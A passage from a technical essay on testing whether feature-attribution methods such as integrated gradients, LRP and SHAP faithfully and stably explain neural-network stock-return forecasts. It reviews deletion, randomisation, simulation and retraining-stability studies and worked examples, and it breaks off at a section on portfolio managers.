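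A single stock can fail this test even when each contribution is correct as a term in a neuron's sum, so the validator should look at results across many stocks. For example, the neuron that receives +2.00 from value and −1.95 from momentum gives a forecast of 0.05%. LRP ranks value slightly ahead of momentum. But setting value to zero lowers the forecast by only 0.05 points, because the neuron's output cannot go below zero, while setting momentum to zero raises it by 1.95 points.

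### Impossible companies

Replacing one input can create a company that could not exist, as can calculating marginal Shapley values. Return on equity times the book-to-market ratio equals the earnings yield, so a company with a return on equity of 20% and a book-to-market ratio of 0.5 must have an earnings yield of 10%. If the validator replaces only the earnings yield with a market average of 5%, the three figures are inconsistent.

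Drawing the replacement from similar stocks avoids the contradiction. Companies with nearly the same return on equity and book-to-market ratio have earnings yields close to 10%, so the altered company remains realistic. But the forecast will hardly change, even if the network relies heavily on the earnings yield, because this test measures only the information an input adds to the others. To see the combined effect of all three figures, the validator can replace them together with those of another real company.

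*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) demonstrates this trade-off with three simple models of a series observed at two dates, in which the later value depends on the earlier one. The table shows how much importance several methods assigned to the earlier value. FIT and WinIT replace missing values with realistic ones drawn from a learned model of the data.

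| What the model uses | KernelSHAP | Integrated gradients | FIT and WinIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later value only | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Both values | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Both, but the earlier value's effect cancels out in all real data | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

FIT and WinIT miss a real effect in the second model. The paper instead counts the 0.20 that the other two methods give in the third row as an error, because the second model behaves exactly like the first on real data. A stock network could contain a similar term, such as a multiple of the difference between the earnings yield and the product of the other two ratios. That difference is zero for every real company, so the term has no effect on correct data, but a wrong earnings yield from a data supplier would change the forecast. Whether the term deserves credit depends on whether the explanation is meant to cover incorrect data.

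The paper also argues more broadly that one score per input and date cannot represent how a time-series model combines its inputs. Suppose one network forecasts a stock's return, in percent, by multiplying its momentum scores from November and February, and another does so by averaging them. If both scores are 1 and the reference is zero, both networks forecast 1%, and integrated gradients and Shapley values attribute 0.5 percentage points to each date. The attributions are identical even though, if November's score were −1, the first network would forecast −1% and the second 0%.

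The paper's argument is less settled than its title suggests. According to the abstract, the problem is how existing methods calculate the scores, not the use of a single number, but a later section calls the single number the root of the problem. The paper also claims that both marginal and conditional SHAP give the earlier value credit in the first model, but its own KernelSHAP result is 0.00, so the claim holds only for conditional SHAP. As a remedy, the paper proposes a table of influences indexed by source variable, target variable and date, but finding a reliable way to fill it in remains an open problem.

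### Does the order beat a random one?

In *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?*, Kechyn (2026) ran deletion and insertion tests on a network that forecasts grocery sales. The network learned from 174,685 series, each covering one product in one store. It uses the past 90 days of sales and promotions to predict the next 16 days of sales. For 30 randomly chosen series, Kechyn compared the attribution order with a random order and measured the average gap between the curves the two orders produced.

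| Test | Mean gap | Standard deviation across series | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.00003 |
| Insertion | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.003 |

The attribution order clearly beats a random one on average, and repeating the tests with five different samples of reference data gave similar results. But the results vary widely across series. If the gaps between the two orders follow a normal distribution, the attribution order does worse than random for about one series in four on the insertion test and one in five or six on the deletion test. A fund with similar results could defend its attribution method in general, but not every explanation of an individual stock forecast.

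It is also unclear which explanation passed the tests. Kechyn mainly proposes revealing groups of inputs in a fixed order and recording how the forecast changes at each step. These changes add up exactly to the total change in the forecast but, unlike Shapley values, they depend on the order. The deletion and insertion tests instead rank individual days, and their results depend on a sample of reference data for SHAP, so they seem to support the SHAP ranking and not the group contributions.

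*NVExplain* (Li, Ravikiran and Gautam, 2026) uses a stricter comparison. It replaces the values on the past dates that a method ranks highest with the average of the data. The method passes on a forecast date if the forecast moves by at least a minimum amount, and by clearly more than when the values on random or low-ranked dates are replaced. The tests used the forecasting model MOMENT and four datasets, of which only the exchange rates are financial. The table shows the percentage of forecast dates on which each method passed.

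| Method | Exchange rates | Industrial monitoring | Illness | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 17.3 | 13.9 | 17.0 | 7.4 |
| Attention weights | 13.3 | 21.8 | 15.6 | 54.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 83.8 | 83.8 | 76.1 | 48.5 |
| TimeSHAP, a version of SHAP for sequences | 67.6 | 99.1 | 44.4 | 64.8 |
| NVExplain | 88.9 | 99.1 | 67.1 | 96.3 |

Attention weights did worse than a random ranking on the exchange-rate and illness data, which is a good reason to test them before presenting them as an explanation. Integrated gradients did well on the exchange-rate data but passed less than half the time on the weather data, so a good result on one kind of data may not carry over to another.

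NVExplain's own scores need more caution, because Li and colleagues developed the method they were testing and call the results preliminary. NVExplain measures how much the network's internal representation changes each time the input window moves forward one step, and a date's score is a weighted sum of these changes. Each date's sum includes every term in the next date's sum plus one more, and no term can be negative. The formula as printed therefore also scores older dates at least as high as newer ones, whatever the data or the network.

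If the software follows this formula, a rule that doesn't use the model could have produced the same ranking and the same pass rates. Random order is therefore too weak a baseline. For stock returns, the validator could also compare the attributions with a ranking of inputs by their distance from the reference, which doesn't require the network either. If the attributions don't outperform this ranking, they add little to a list of the company's most unusual characteristics.

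The pass rule sets the minimum movement relative to the forecast. Return forecasts are often close to zero, so the rule would also need a threshold in percentage points.

### Randomising the network

Changing a model can show whether an explanation depends on it. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two such tests for image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One replaces the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and recalculates the attributions. The other trains a new network on shuffled labels. In both cases the attributions should change substantially.

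Suppose randomizing the small network's output weights changes them from 1 and 0.5 to −1 and 1. The forecast for the same stock becomes −1%. Integrated gradients passes the test because its attributions also change, from +2.33 to +0.67 points for value and from +0.17 to −1.67 points for momentum. A method whose attributions stayed roughly the same would fail.

Adebayo and colleagues found that guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the way back through the network, produced almost the same picture however many layers they randomised. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after they had randomised many layers, and the absolute attributions kept a similar ranking. But the ranking of the signed attributions lost its correlation with the original almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

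The absolute values of the attributions can stay similar across different networks because integrated gradients multiplies the average slope by the distance from the reference. If a stock's momentum is four standard deviations above average and its other scores are near zero, almost any network will give momentum a large positive or negative attribution. The validator should therefore compare signed attributions for many stocks.

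The randomisation test works as a pass-or-fail check but not as a way to rank methods. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that pure noise gets an excellent score because it does not resemble the original attributions. In their image experiments, several versions of LRP scored worse than gradient methods on the randomisation test but better on a replacement test. This is partly because randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If an input has no effect on the lower layers' output, a faithful method must give it zero attribution both before and after randomisation.

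The label-shuffling test can be adapted to return forecasts by shuffling each month's returns among the stocks and retraining the network. The test matters more here than for images, because even a network trained on real returns has fitted a lot of noise. If momentum's average absolute attribution is 0.20 points with real returns and 0.15 with shuffled ones, then noise alone can produce attributions three quarters as large as those from real returns, even though the attributions may describe both networks correctly.

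### Recovering known drivers

In simulated data, the researcher decides which inputs drive the outcome. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) is software that inserts a pattern at a known place in an artificial time series and scores how well an attribution method finds it. It is built for classification, but the same idea would suit the return simulation suggested earlier for LRP, in which volatility controls the effect of momentum.

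If volatility gets no attribution, either the explanation missed it or the network did not learn the pattern. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes between the inputs that drive the data and those that drive the model, and argues that an explanation should be judged by the latter. With a signal as weak as the one in stock returns, the two could easily differ. The validator should therefore first change volatility directly. If the forecast responds, the network uses volatility and the explanation is wrong to leave it out.

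A hand-built network avoids the problem because its behaviour is known exactly. *XAI-Units* (2025) recommends such models for this reason. The two-neuron network is a small example, and running new software on it would quickly reveal a wrong reference or a mishandled bias.

Even when the model is known, it can be unclear which attribution is correct. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues report significant limitations in nine widely used methods, on images, tables and time series. But they start from a framework that defines an input's true importance as the change in output when that input alone is removed. For the example stock, this gives 2.5 and 0.5, which add up to 3. No complete method can match these values, because its attributions must add up to 2.5. Some of the reported errors may therefore come from the definition.

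One simulation study does come from finance. In *Interpretability in deep learning for finance*, Brigo, Huang and colleagues (2021) used the Heston model, a standard model of option prices in which volatility varies randomly, to generate 10,000 sets of 88 option volatilities. They trained networks to recover the model's five parameters from these volatilities, then compared the attributions with what traders and theorists know about the model. For example, the initial level of volatility should depend mainly on short-dated options with strike prices close to the current share price.

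Shapley values for a fully connected network showed this pattern, and Brigo and colleagues concluded that Shapley values were more reliable than DeepLIFT, LRP and LIME (which fits a simple model around one prediction). But the comparison was uneven, because they examined the Shapley values separately for each of the five parameters and judged the other methods on attributions for all five combined. Combining parameters that depend on different options could blur the pattern with any method. They also judged the match by financial intuition, without a numerical score.

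### What complete attributions cannot tell

An attribution can pass all these tests and still be a poor guide to what would happen if an input changed slightly. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that complete and linear attribution methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP, can be no better than random guessing at showing how a sufficiently flexible model behaves near an input.

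Two networks with momentum as their only input show why:

Network C: forecast = ReLU(M)

Network D: forecast = 3·ReLU(M) − 4·ReLU(M − 0.5)

Networks C and D both forecast 0% when momentum (M) is 0 and 1% when it is 1. With M = 0 as the reference, any complete method must therefore attribute 1.0 percentage point to momentum in both networks at M = 1. But if momentum rises from 1 to 1.1, C's forecast rises to 1.1% and D's falls to 0.9%. By linearity, the same problem occurs in larger models, because adding the same function of other inputs to both networks changes their attributions by the same amounts.

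The theorem requires two conditions. First, the class of models must be rich enough that a model's behaviour near the stock does not restrict its behaviour further away. Neural networks easily satisfy this condition. A linear model fails it because its slope is the same everywhere, so dividing an attribution by the change in the input gives that slope, and hence the effect of any further change. Second, the references must extend beyond the neighbourhood of the stock, since otherwise there is no distant region where the model can offset a different local slope.

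This worst-case result shows that such networks exist and that the attributions alone cannot rule them out, but it does not show that every trained network behaves like D. The theorem does not cover the plain slope, because the slope is not a complete attribution. The slope gives the right answer for small changes, +1 for C and −1 for D, but it can also mislead about larger ones.

The alternative is to state the question precisely and ask the model directly. If a client wants to know how the forecast for the example stock depends on its momentum, the analyst can keep V at 2, change M and recalculate:

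| Momentum score | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.0% |

The forecast is lowest at a score of −1 and rises on either side. We can see this from the five forecasts, but not from momentum's attribution of 0.17.

When a model has many inputs, the analyst cannot try every combination. Deza, Travers and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretability in Safety-Critical Financial Trading Systems*, use the network's slopes to choose which inputs to change. Their trading system forecasts daily prices for eight US stocks from market data and Twitter sentiment. The algorithm repeatedly makes a small change to the input with the steepest slope, keeping it within its historical range. In one case, unfavourable changes cut the system's return from 21.3% to 7.7%.

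They also found that forecast errors alone were not enough to make trading unprofitable. A system that buys whenever the expected return is positive will still buy if the forecast drops from 4% to 2%. For the same reason, a fund that buys the top tenth of stocks should test whether a change in the forecast moves a stock across the cutoff.

Stock descriptors that are each within their normal range can still contradict one another and describe an impossible company. The analyst can avoid this by changing an underlying figure and recalculating every descriptor that depends on it, so that the new forecast is for a company that could exist. For example, raising the share price by 10% increases momentum and market value and lowers every ratio with market value in the denominator by about 9%.

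## Checking whether the explanation is stable and means anything economically

The tests in the previous section apply to one trained network. Fund managers retrain their networks regularly, and two networks with nearly the same forecasts can have very different attributions. Even attributions that stay stable after retraining show only which inputs the model relies on, and those inputs may have little to do with why share prices move.

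### Three models with one forecast

Let x₁ be a company's earnings yield and x₂ its book-to-market ratio, both standardised, and suppose both equal 1. Three linear models give this company the same forecast:

| Model | Forecast | Earnings yield | Book-to-market |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1% | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5·x₁ + 0.5·x₂ | 1% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2·x₁ − x₂ | 1% | 2 | −1 |

LRP, DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and marginal Shapley values all give these attributions when the reference is zero for both inputs, and each row correctly describes its own model. But a client would conclude from the first row that book-to-market was irrelevant, and from the third that a high ratio counted against the stock.

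All three models have the form

0.5·(x₁ + x₂) + k·(x₁ − x₂)

where k is 0.5, 0 and 1.5 respectively. They differ only in how they treat the gap between the two scores. If the scores have a correlation of 0.95, the gap has a standard deviation of only 0.32, so most stocks provide little evidence about k.

### How noise moves the attributions

Suppose a regression estimates k from 60 months of returns, and the return per unit of gap varies from month to month with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The standard error of k is then 4/√60, or about 0.52. The first two models differ by 0.5 in k, which is less than one standard error, so the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish between them.

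Each time the manager refits the model, one month leaves the window and another enters, which typically changes the estimate of k by 0.09. Over a year of monthly refits, the typical change is 0.33. For the company above, that moves earnings yield's attribution by a third of a percentage point and book-to-market's by the same amount in the opposite direction, even though the forecast stays at 1% and nothing about the market has changed.

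Nakagawa and colleagues refit their model monthly. Many US studies, including *The Uncertainty of Machine Learning Predictions in Asset Pricing* (2025), refit once a year. Annual refitting makes the changes rarer, but each one can be larger.

A network can also reach different solutions from the same data, depending on its random starting point. Statisticians call the existence of many equally accurate models the Rashomon effect. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) reports that researchers have proved in specific cases that noisy data tend to allow more such models, and monthly returns are very noisy. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) kept the ten best models for each of 81 datasets. In one dataset, the explanations ranked the same input first for one model and eleventh out of 20 for another, although the models were almost equally accurate.

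### When correlated inputs change places

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no method can always produce a ranking of interchangeable inputs that is faithful to each model, stable across retraining and free of ties. Their argument is that if one good model relies more on earnings yield and another more on book-to-market, the ranking must change between models, declare a tie or be wrong about one of them.

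They also give a formula for how often two inputs change places. Let Δ be the average difference in importance across retrained models and σ its standard deviation. If the differences are roughly normal, the share of models that reverse the usual order is

Φ(−Δ/σ)

where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function. With Δ = 0.05 and σ = 0.15, 37% of models reverse the order. Averaging the attributions of 25 models cuts σ to a fifth, and the reversal rate falls to 5%.

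For correlation to cause reversals, the inputs must also be similarly important. In boosted trees trained on breast-cancer measurements, two inputs with a correlation of 0.98 changed places 48% of the time. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, changed places only 2% of the time. In the Lending Club loan data, no correlated pair was unstable.

On the cancer data, 87% of pairs of features were unstable in neural networks, compared with 37% in trees. A pair was unstable if its order reversed more than 10% of the time. Recalculating the SHAP values of one fixed network with different background samples made only 11% of pairs unstable, so most of the instability came from retraining. The dataset has only 569 patients, so the exact percentages may not apply to stocks.

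Averaging many models helps less than the paper's summary suggests. The summary gives a reversal rate below 1% with 25 models. This held for simulated data, but the worst pair in the cancer data still reversed 30% of the time. The rate fell to zero with 50 models, probably because only 50 models existed, so only one average was possible.

### What happened to return models

The most direct evidence on return forecasts comes from *Deep learning model fragility and implications for financial stability and regulation*, a Bank of England staff paper by Kumar, Koshiyama and colleagues (2023). Using daily returns of 75 FTSE 100 stocks from 2001 to 2019, they trained LSTMs and gated recurrent units (GRUs, a simpler relative of the LSTM) with different random seeds, learning rates, hidden layer sizes and other settings. They explained every model with DeepSHAP, then scored how similar each pair of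 models was in its explanations and, separately, in its forecasts, from 0 for the least similar pair to 100 for the most similar. They then used a regression to estimate how much changing each setting lowered the score.

| Test period and network | Explanations: intercept | Explanations: different seed | Forecasts: intercept | Forecasts: different seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–2006, LSTM | 59.6 | −6.4 | 86.1 | −3.9 |
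| 2005–2006, GRU | 52.0 | −8.0 | 85.0 | −1.2 |
| 2007–2008, LSTM | 52.9 | −6.4 | 88.9 | −2.5 |
| 2007–2008, GRU | 55.3 | −7.4 | 88.8 | −1.1 |

Kumar and colleagues read the intercepts as average similarity and conclude that the models make similar forecasts for different reasons. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because forecast and explanation scores are each scaled by the largest gap on their own measure. Suppose the gaps between the forecasts of four pairs are 0, 1, 1 and 10, and the gaps between their explanations are 0, 1, 1 and 2.5. The two middle pairs score 90 for forecasts and 60 for explanations, although the gap is 1 in both cases. A few badly trained models could therefore make all the other forecasts look alike. This may have happened here, because a different learning rate lowered forecast similarity by 12 to 29 points.

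The seed results are more convincing. Changing the seed lowered the similarity of explanations by 6 to 8 points, with standard errors of about 1, but significantly affected forecasts in only one of the four cases. The true standard errors are probably larger, because each model appears in many pairs. The stock of the housebuilder Barratt Developments was the most important input in 12% of the most accurate models and the least important in 31%. Some attributions also changed sign.

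Part of this instability may come from DeepSHAP, which can give different attributions to networks that compute the same function. Kumar and colleagues leave that question to later research. Their linear benchmark had stable coefficients across settings, but a linear regression with a unique solution doesn't depend on random starting values. New data would still have changed its coefficients, as in the example with k.

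No published study appears to have measured how seeds change the attributions of a monthly model that ranks thousands of stocks. *Trained, Frozen, or Absent* (2026) measures performance rather than attributions, comparing stock-ranking networks with and without a simulated quantum component. The seed determines which 60,000 of about 190,000 training sequences each network is trained on. Within one test period, the Sharpe ratios of identically designed networks had a standard deviation of up to 1.70 across seeds, while the largest average difference between designs was 0.60. Since every network was tested on the same returns, the seeds must have led to quite different portfolios, and the attributions probably changed too.

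### A procedure for retraining and reporting

Researchers often average forecasts over several seeds. Barendse and Cheng average three networks, and *Large and Deep Factor Models* (2024) repeats its experiments with ten seeds. An analyst can reuse such an ensemble to test the explanation:

1. Train about ten networks that differ only in their seed, then repeat this on other data windows. *Decomposing Rank Reversals under Temporal Nonstationarity* (2026) uses windows of 16 months, 64 months and the full history. Its data start in 1987, so the two longer windows are identical for forecasts up to January 1993. The analyst should check that the windows really differ.
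2. Explain the same stocks in every network, with the same method and reference.
3. Count how often each attribution changes sign and how often pairs of inputs change places.
4. Add up the attributions of related descriptors and repeat the count for the groups.
5. Report the average with its range across networks.

The table shows how this might look for one stock and five seeds, in percentage points.

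| Network | Earnings yield | Book-to-market | Value, total | Momentum | Forecast minus reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | −0.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The client can learn that value adds about 1.0 point (range 0.9 to 1.1) and momentum about 0.1 (range −0.1 to 0.3), though the sign of momentum's contribution is uncertain because its range includes zero. The order of the two value descriptors reverses in two of the five networks, so the analyst should not report either as more important. If the fund trades on the average of the five forecasts, the averaged attributions also explain the forecast it uses. If it trades on network 3 alone, the client needs to see network 3's figures next to the range.

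*RoSHAP* (2026) uses the whole distribution of attributions across samples. This would show, for example, whether the networks split into two groups with different attributions, which an average would hide.

To test whether an order is stable, Caraker and colleagues divide the average difference by its standard error and look for a result above 1.96. Such a result shows that the order of the averages is clear, but not that any single network is reliable. By their formula, a result of exactly 1.96 implies that about 19% of models have the opposite order if it was calculated from five models, and about 35% if it was calculated from 25, so it is safer to count how many models reverse the order.

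How stable an explanation looks also depends on whether the full ranking or only the top inputs are compared. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) retrained several models on transport data. The linear model had the most stable ranking over all 47 inputs, but tree ensembles had the most stable top five. Two retrained versions of the neural network typically shared only two or three of their top five inputs. Clients usually see only the top of the list, so those inputs are the ones to check for stability.

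Grouping works best when related descriptors have similar scores. For a company with an earnings yield score of 3 and a book-to-market score of 1, the three models from the first example forecast 3%, 2% and 5%, and the total for value varies just as much. The grouped figure is unstable here because the forecasts themselves differ.

### A single score for reliability

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose a reliability index. They make a small change, such as adding noise to the inputs, duplicating an input, retraining the model or moving to the next date, and measure how far the attributions move on average. If this distance is D, the index is

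1/(1 + D)

so it equals 1 when the attributions do not move and approaches 0 as they move further.

If the model x₁ is the one in use and the other two are retrained versions, the attributions move from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) and (2, −1), distances of 0.71 and 1.41. The average distance is 1.06 and the index is 0.49. Value's total attribution is 1 in all three models, so its distance is zero and its index is 1.

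With this ordinary distance, the index depends on the unit of the forecast. If the network outputs 1% as 0.01 rather than 1, every distance shrinks by a factor of 100 and the index for the same three models rises from 0.49 to 0.99. Analysts should therefore divide the attributions by a common scale, such as the standard deviation of the forecasts, before comparing models.

Another problem with the version for duplicated inputs is that, as Sengupta and colleagues define it, the calculation drops the duplicate's attribution instead of adding it to the other input's. For the model 0.5·x₁ + 0.5·x₂, this leaves an attribution of 0.5, although the attribution would be 1.0 in a model with a single value input. A method that splits credit between duplicates therefore scores badly even if it satisfies completeness.

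Sengupta and colleagues find that SHAP and integrated gradients are often unreliable on brain signals, human movement, electricity demand and images, while statistical measures of dependence score higher. Mutual information, one of those measures, depends only on the inputs and outputs, so it can hardly change when a retrained model makes similar forecasts, but it does not divide a forecast among its inputs. The index does not replace tests of faithfulness, because a method that always gave every input the same attribution would score a perfect 1. Sengupta and colleagues present it as a complement to those tests.

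### Has the market changed, or only the model?

Suppose last year's model and this year's are applied to the same data for the same group of stocks. If momentum adds 0.30 points to the average forecast in last year's model and 0.10 in this year's, the difference comes from the change in the model.

The analyst first checks whether the random seeds could explain the fall of 0.20. If ten networks per year give attributions with a standard deviation of 0.04, the fall is far too large to come from the seeds, so the new returns must have changed the model. But those returns also contain noise, and all ten networks learned from the same noise. To measure its effect, the analyst can resample whole months of training data, since stocks move together within a month, then refit both years' models on each sample and recalculate the difference. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.15 across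 these samples, a fall of 0.20 is weak evidence that the market has changed.

*Time-varying neural network for stock return prediction* (2020) finds that the importance of its inputs varies considerably from year to year and falls during market distress. It suggests that industry-wide shocks explain more of the differences between stocks at such times. This is plausible, but estimation noise could account for some of the variation.

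A longer training window makes attributions steadier, but not always more relevant. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (2025) proves a bound on forecast error with separate terms for an unsuitable model, limited data and changes in market conditions since the training period. Adding more history reduces the error from limited data but can increase the error from changed conditions. Attributions from 50 years of data may therefore be very stable but partly reflect market relationships that no longer hold.

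### Repeatable attributions can still be unhelpful

Uddin (2026), in *When Does Shapley-Guided Ensembling Help?*, tested whether repeatable attributions are useful for detecting fraud in 590,540 card payments. This is the study, cited earlier as *Explainable Graph Neural Networks for Interbank Contagion Surveillance*, whose LSTM attributions were the most consistent across retraining.

| | LSTM | Boosted trees |
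|---|---|---|
| Agreement of importance rankings across three seeds (1 = identical) | 0.951 | 0.907 |
| Share of a fraud prediction lost when the top ten inputs are replaced | 38% | 56% |
| Average precision on later payments | 0.353 | 0.503 |

Random guessing would have an average precision of about 0.03. The LSTM's attributions were more repeatable, but it predicted less well, and its top ten inputs accounted for less of its output.

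Uddin then combined the two models, weighting them for each payment by how well their attributions agreed. The combination scored 0.5045, compared with 0.5025 for the trees alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Uddin had predicted, before looking at the test data, that the method would help more where the LSTM's attributions were more repeatable, but the gain was slightly smaller there. The LSTM was much weaker than the trees, so any weighting could have helped only a little, and the result does not rule out gains elsewhere. Three seeds are also too few to measure stability precisely.

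Training can even make a model's attributions stable. *SHAP-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust Interpretability in Asset Pricing* (2025) alters the inputs during training in the directions indicated by their SHAP values. On US stocks from 2020 to 2024, this raised the correlation of importance rankings between market regimes from 0.20 to 0.90, and the main inputs shifted from momentum to measures such as volatility. The thesis presents this as an improvement for risk management. But when training aims for stable attributions, their stability is weak evidence about the market. If momentum's effect changes between regimes, a model trained this way may miss the change.

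### Why the studies name different factors

Demirbaga and Xu (2024), in *Empirical Asset Pricing Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, fitted four kinds of model to the same 209 characteristics. Their boosted trees and single decision tree relied mostly on past prices, while their neural network and a nearest-neighbour model, which forecasts from the most similar past cases, relied on company fundamentals. *Industry return prediction via interpretable deep learning* (2025) uses a network that selects its own inputs, and ranks those inputs by how much they contribute to the network's performance. The table shows these results alongside those from earlier sections.

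| Study | Market and period | Model | Measure | Leading inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Factor Model | Japan, February 2016 | Feed-forward network | LRP, top fifth of stocks | Quality and value |
| Deep Recurrent Factor Model | Japan, March 2015 | LSTM | LRP, top fifth of stocks | Value and size |
| Gu, Kelly and Xiu | US, 1957–2016 | Several | Loss of R² in training data | Price trends, liquidity, volatility |
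| Goulet Coulombe and colleagues | US, 1973–2021 | Boosted trees | Shapley values of the Sharpe ratio | Risk and earnings |
| Demirbaga and Xu | US, 1957–2022 | Boosted trees | Average absolute SHAP value | Highest daily return, 52-week high, momentum |
| Demirbaga and Xu | US, 1957–2022 | Neural network | SHAP | Short interest, revenue growth, firm age |
| *Industry return prediction via interpretable deep learning* | US industry portfolios | Network with input selection | Contribution to performance | Valuation ratios, then past returns |

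Two other studies highlight different predictors. *Significance of predictors* (2026) uses SHAP to rank 166 characteristics and puts momentum and trading measures first. Leippold, Wang and Zhou find that liquidity stands out in the Chinese market, in contrast to earlier US results.

Counting how many of these studies favor each factor would mix different measures, because some studies divide forecasts among the inputs while others measure accuracy or portfolio performance. The factors also contain different numbers of descriptors, which affects how much credit each factor can receive.

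*Deep Learning for Conditional Asset Pricing Models* (2025) finds that most macroeconomic variables affect its model's return forecasts more than company characteristics do. But a macroeconomic variable such as an interest rate is the same for every stock in a given month, so it can raise or lower all the forecasts without changing their order. It affects a long-short portfolio only if the network combines it with something that differs between companies.

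Several of the US studies use largely the same stocks and decades, so their agreement on momentum partly reflects shared data rather than independent evidence. They also differ in their training windows, targets and samples. Robeco's *Better by design* (2024), an asset manager's summary of the study by Chen, Hanauer and Kalsbach, reports that machine learning tends to beat linear models only under certain choices of this kind.

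Demirbaga and Xu prefer the explanation from the trees, partly because the trees forecast returns better. They report an out-of-sample R² of 0.761 for boosted trees but don't give a unit. If the figure is a fraction, it is about 230 times the best average reported by Peng and Wang and hard to reconcile with a Sharpe ratio of about 1.6. If it means 0.761%, it is high but possible. Until the unit is clear, their accuracy figures are a poor basis for choosing between the explanations.

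To find out whether value really matters more in Japan than in the US, a researcher would have to use the same inputs, model, measure and years in both markets, and report the range of results across random seeds.

### Reliance is not a cause

Suppose investor sentiment, Z, has a variance of 1 and raises both this month's trading volume and next month's returns. The stock's return next month, in percent, is Z plus noise. Its volume score this month is Z plus separate noise that also has a variance of 1. Volume has no effect on returns.

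A model trained only on volume will still learn a coefficient of 0.5, because high volume is a sign of high sentiment. For a stock with a volume score of 2, the forecast is 1%, and all of it is attributed to volume. This attribution is faithful to the model, and with enough data every retrained model will give nearly the same one. But if a trader doubled the volume by trading shares between two of its own accounts, next month's return would not change.

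Adding a measure of sentiment may not solve the problem. If the model received Z itself, volume's coefficient would fall to zero, but a survey measures sentiment with error. If that error also has a variance of 1, volume and the survey each have a coefficient of one third, so the explanation still attributes to volume an effect it did not cause.

*Causal Pitfalls of Feature Attributions in Financial Machine Learning Models* (2025) tests this kind of situation with simulated data. In its asset-pricing scenario, two fundamentals drive returns, and three other inputs correlate with returns only through common causes such as market sentiment. The study trained boosted trees, a feed-forward network and an LSTM, and checked how often the two highest-ranked inputs were the true causes. It gives detailed results only for the trees:

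| Method | Share of the top two that are true causes | Average attribution of causes relative to the others |
|---|---|---|
| The trees' built-in importance | 100% | 7.4 |
| SHAP | 98% | 4.0 |
| Gradient × input | 41% | 1.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 41% | 1.0 |

The study concludes that boosted trees with their built-in importance or SHAP are the most reliable choice. We can learn very little about gradient methods from its results, because those methods rely on a model's slope, and the slope of a tree is zero almost everywhere. The gradient methods scored 41%, close to the 40% expected from picking two of the five inputs at random. In the credit scenario, which has two causes and two other inputs, they scored 50.1%, where chance is 50%. They might do much better on the study's neural networks.

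The good scores of the other two methods are also hard to generalize to real returns. The trees reached an R² of 95%, while return models rarely reach 1%. With so little noise and both causes among the inputs, a model gains little from using the misleading inputs. In real markets, many causes are missing from the data, and the model has to rely on variables that those causes affect. The study also used a single random seed, so it cannot show whether its ranking of methods would hold after retraining. A more useful simulation would lower the R² below 1%, hide one of the causes and repeat the test with many seeds.

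### Explanations that fit a familiar story

Analysts often check an attribution by asking whether it makes economic sense. This can expose gross errors, such as a model that relies on a company's identification number, but it is a weak test because analysts can find an economic story for most results. If five of ten factors have a well-known story, a random ranking has a 78% chance of putting at least one of them in the top two.

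The boosted trees of Demirbaga and Xu show how easily a story can attach itself to correlated inputs. High 12-month momentum raised the forecast, as the literature would lead one to expect, but high 6-month momentum lowered it. They suggest that prices partly reverse in the medium term. However, the two inputs overlap, since the latest six months are part of the twelve. Ignoring compounding, let A be the return over the recent half of the year and B the return over the earlier half, so 12-month momentum is A + B and 6-month momentum is A. A model that forecasts twice the first minus the second gives

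2·(A + B) − A = A + 2B

In the third model from the start of this section, the attribution to 6-month momentum is negative for a recent winner, even though a higher recent return raises the forecast. To test for a reversal, the analyst should change the recent returns, recalculate both momentum measures and see which way the forecast moves.

Retraining makes the temptation worse because, as Kumar and colleagues warn, a developer with several equally accurate models can pick the one whose explanation will pass internal review. In their credit-card experiment, the customer's sex was the most important input in about a tenth of the equally accurate models. A developer could discard those models and present one that relied on repayment history, and the reviewer would never know that equally accurate models had relied most on sex.

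A developer can avoid this by choosing the seeds, groups and reference in advance and keeping the results from every network. A story is also more convincing if it makes a prediction that could fail. Nakagawa and colleagues suggest that Japan's governance code made quality more important in the Deep Factor Model. If so, quality's attribution should be clearly smaller in networks trained only on data from before the code, and it should not have risen as much in countries without one.

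## Using explanations in model validation, client reporting and supervision

A portfolio manager, a validator, a client and a supervisor may all look at the same attribution to make different decisions, and each needs other evidence as well.

### The portfolio manager

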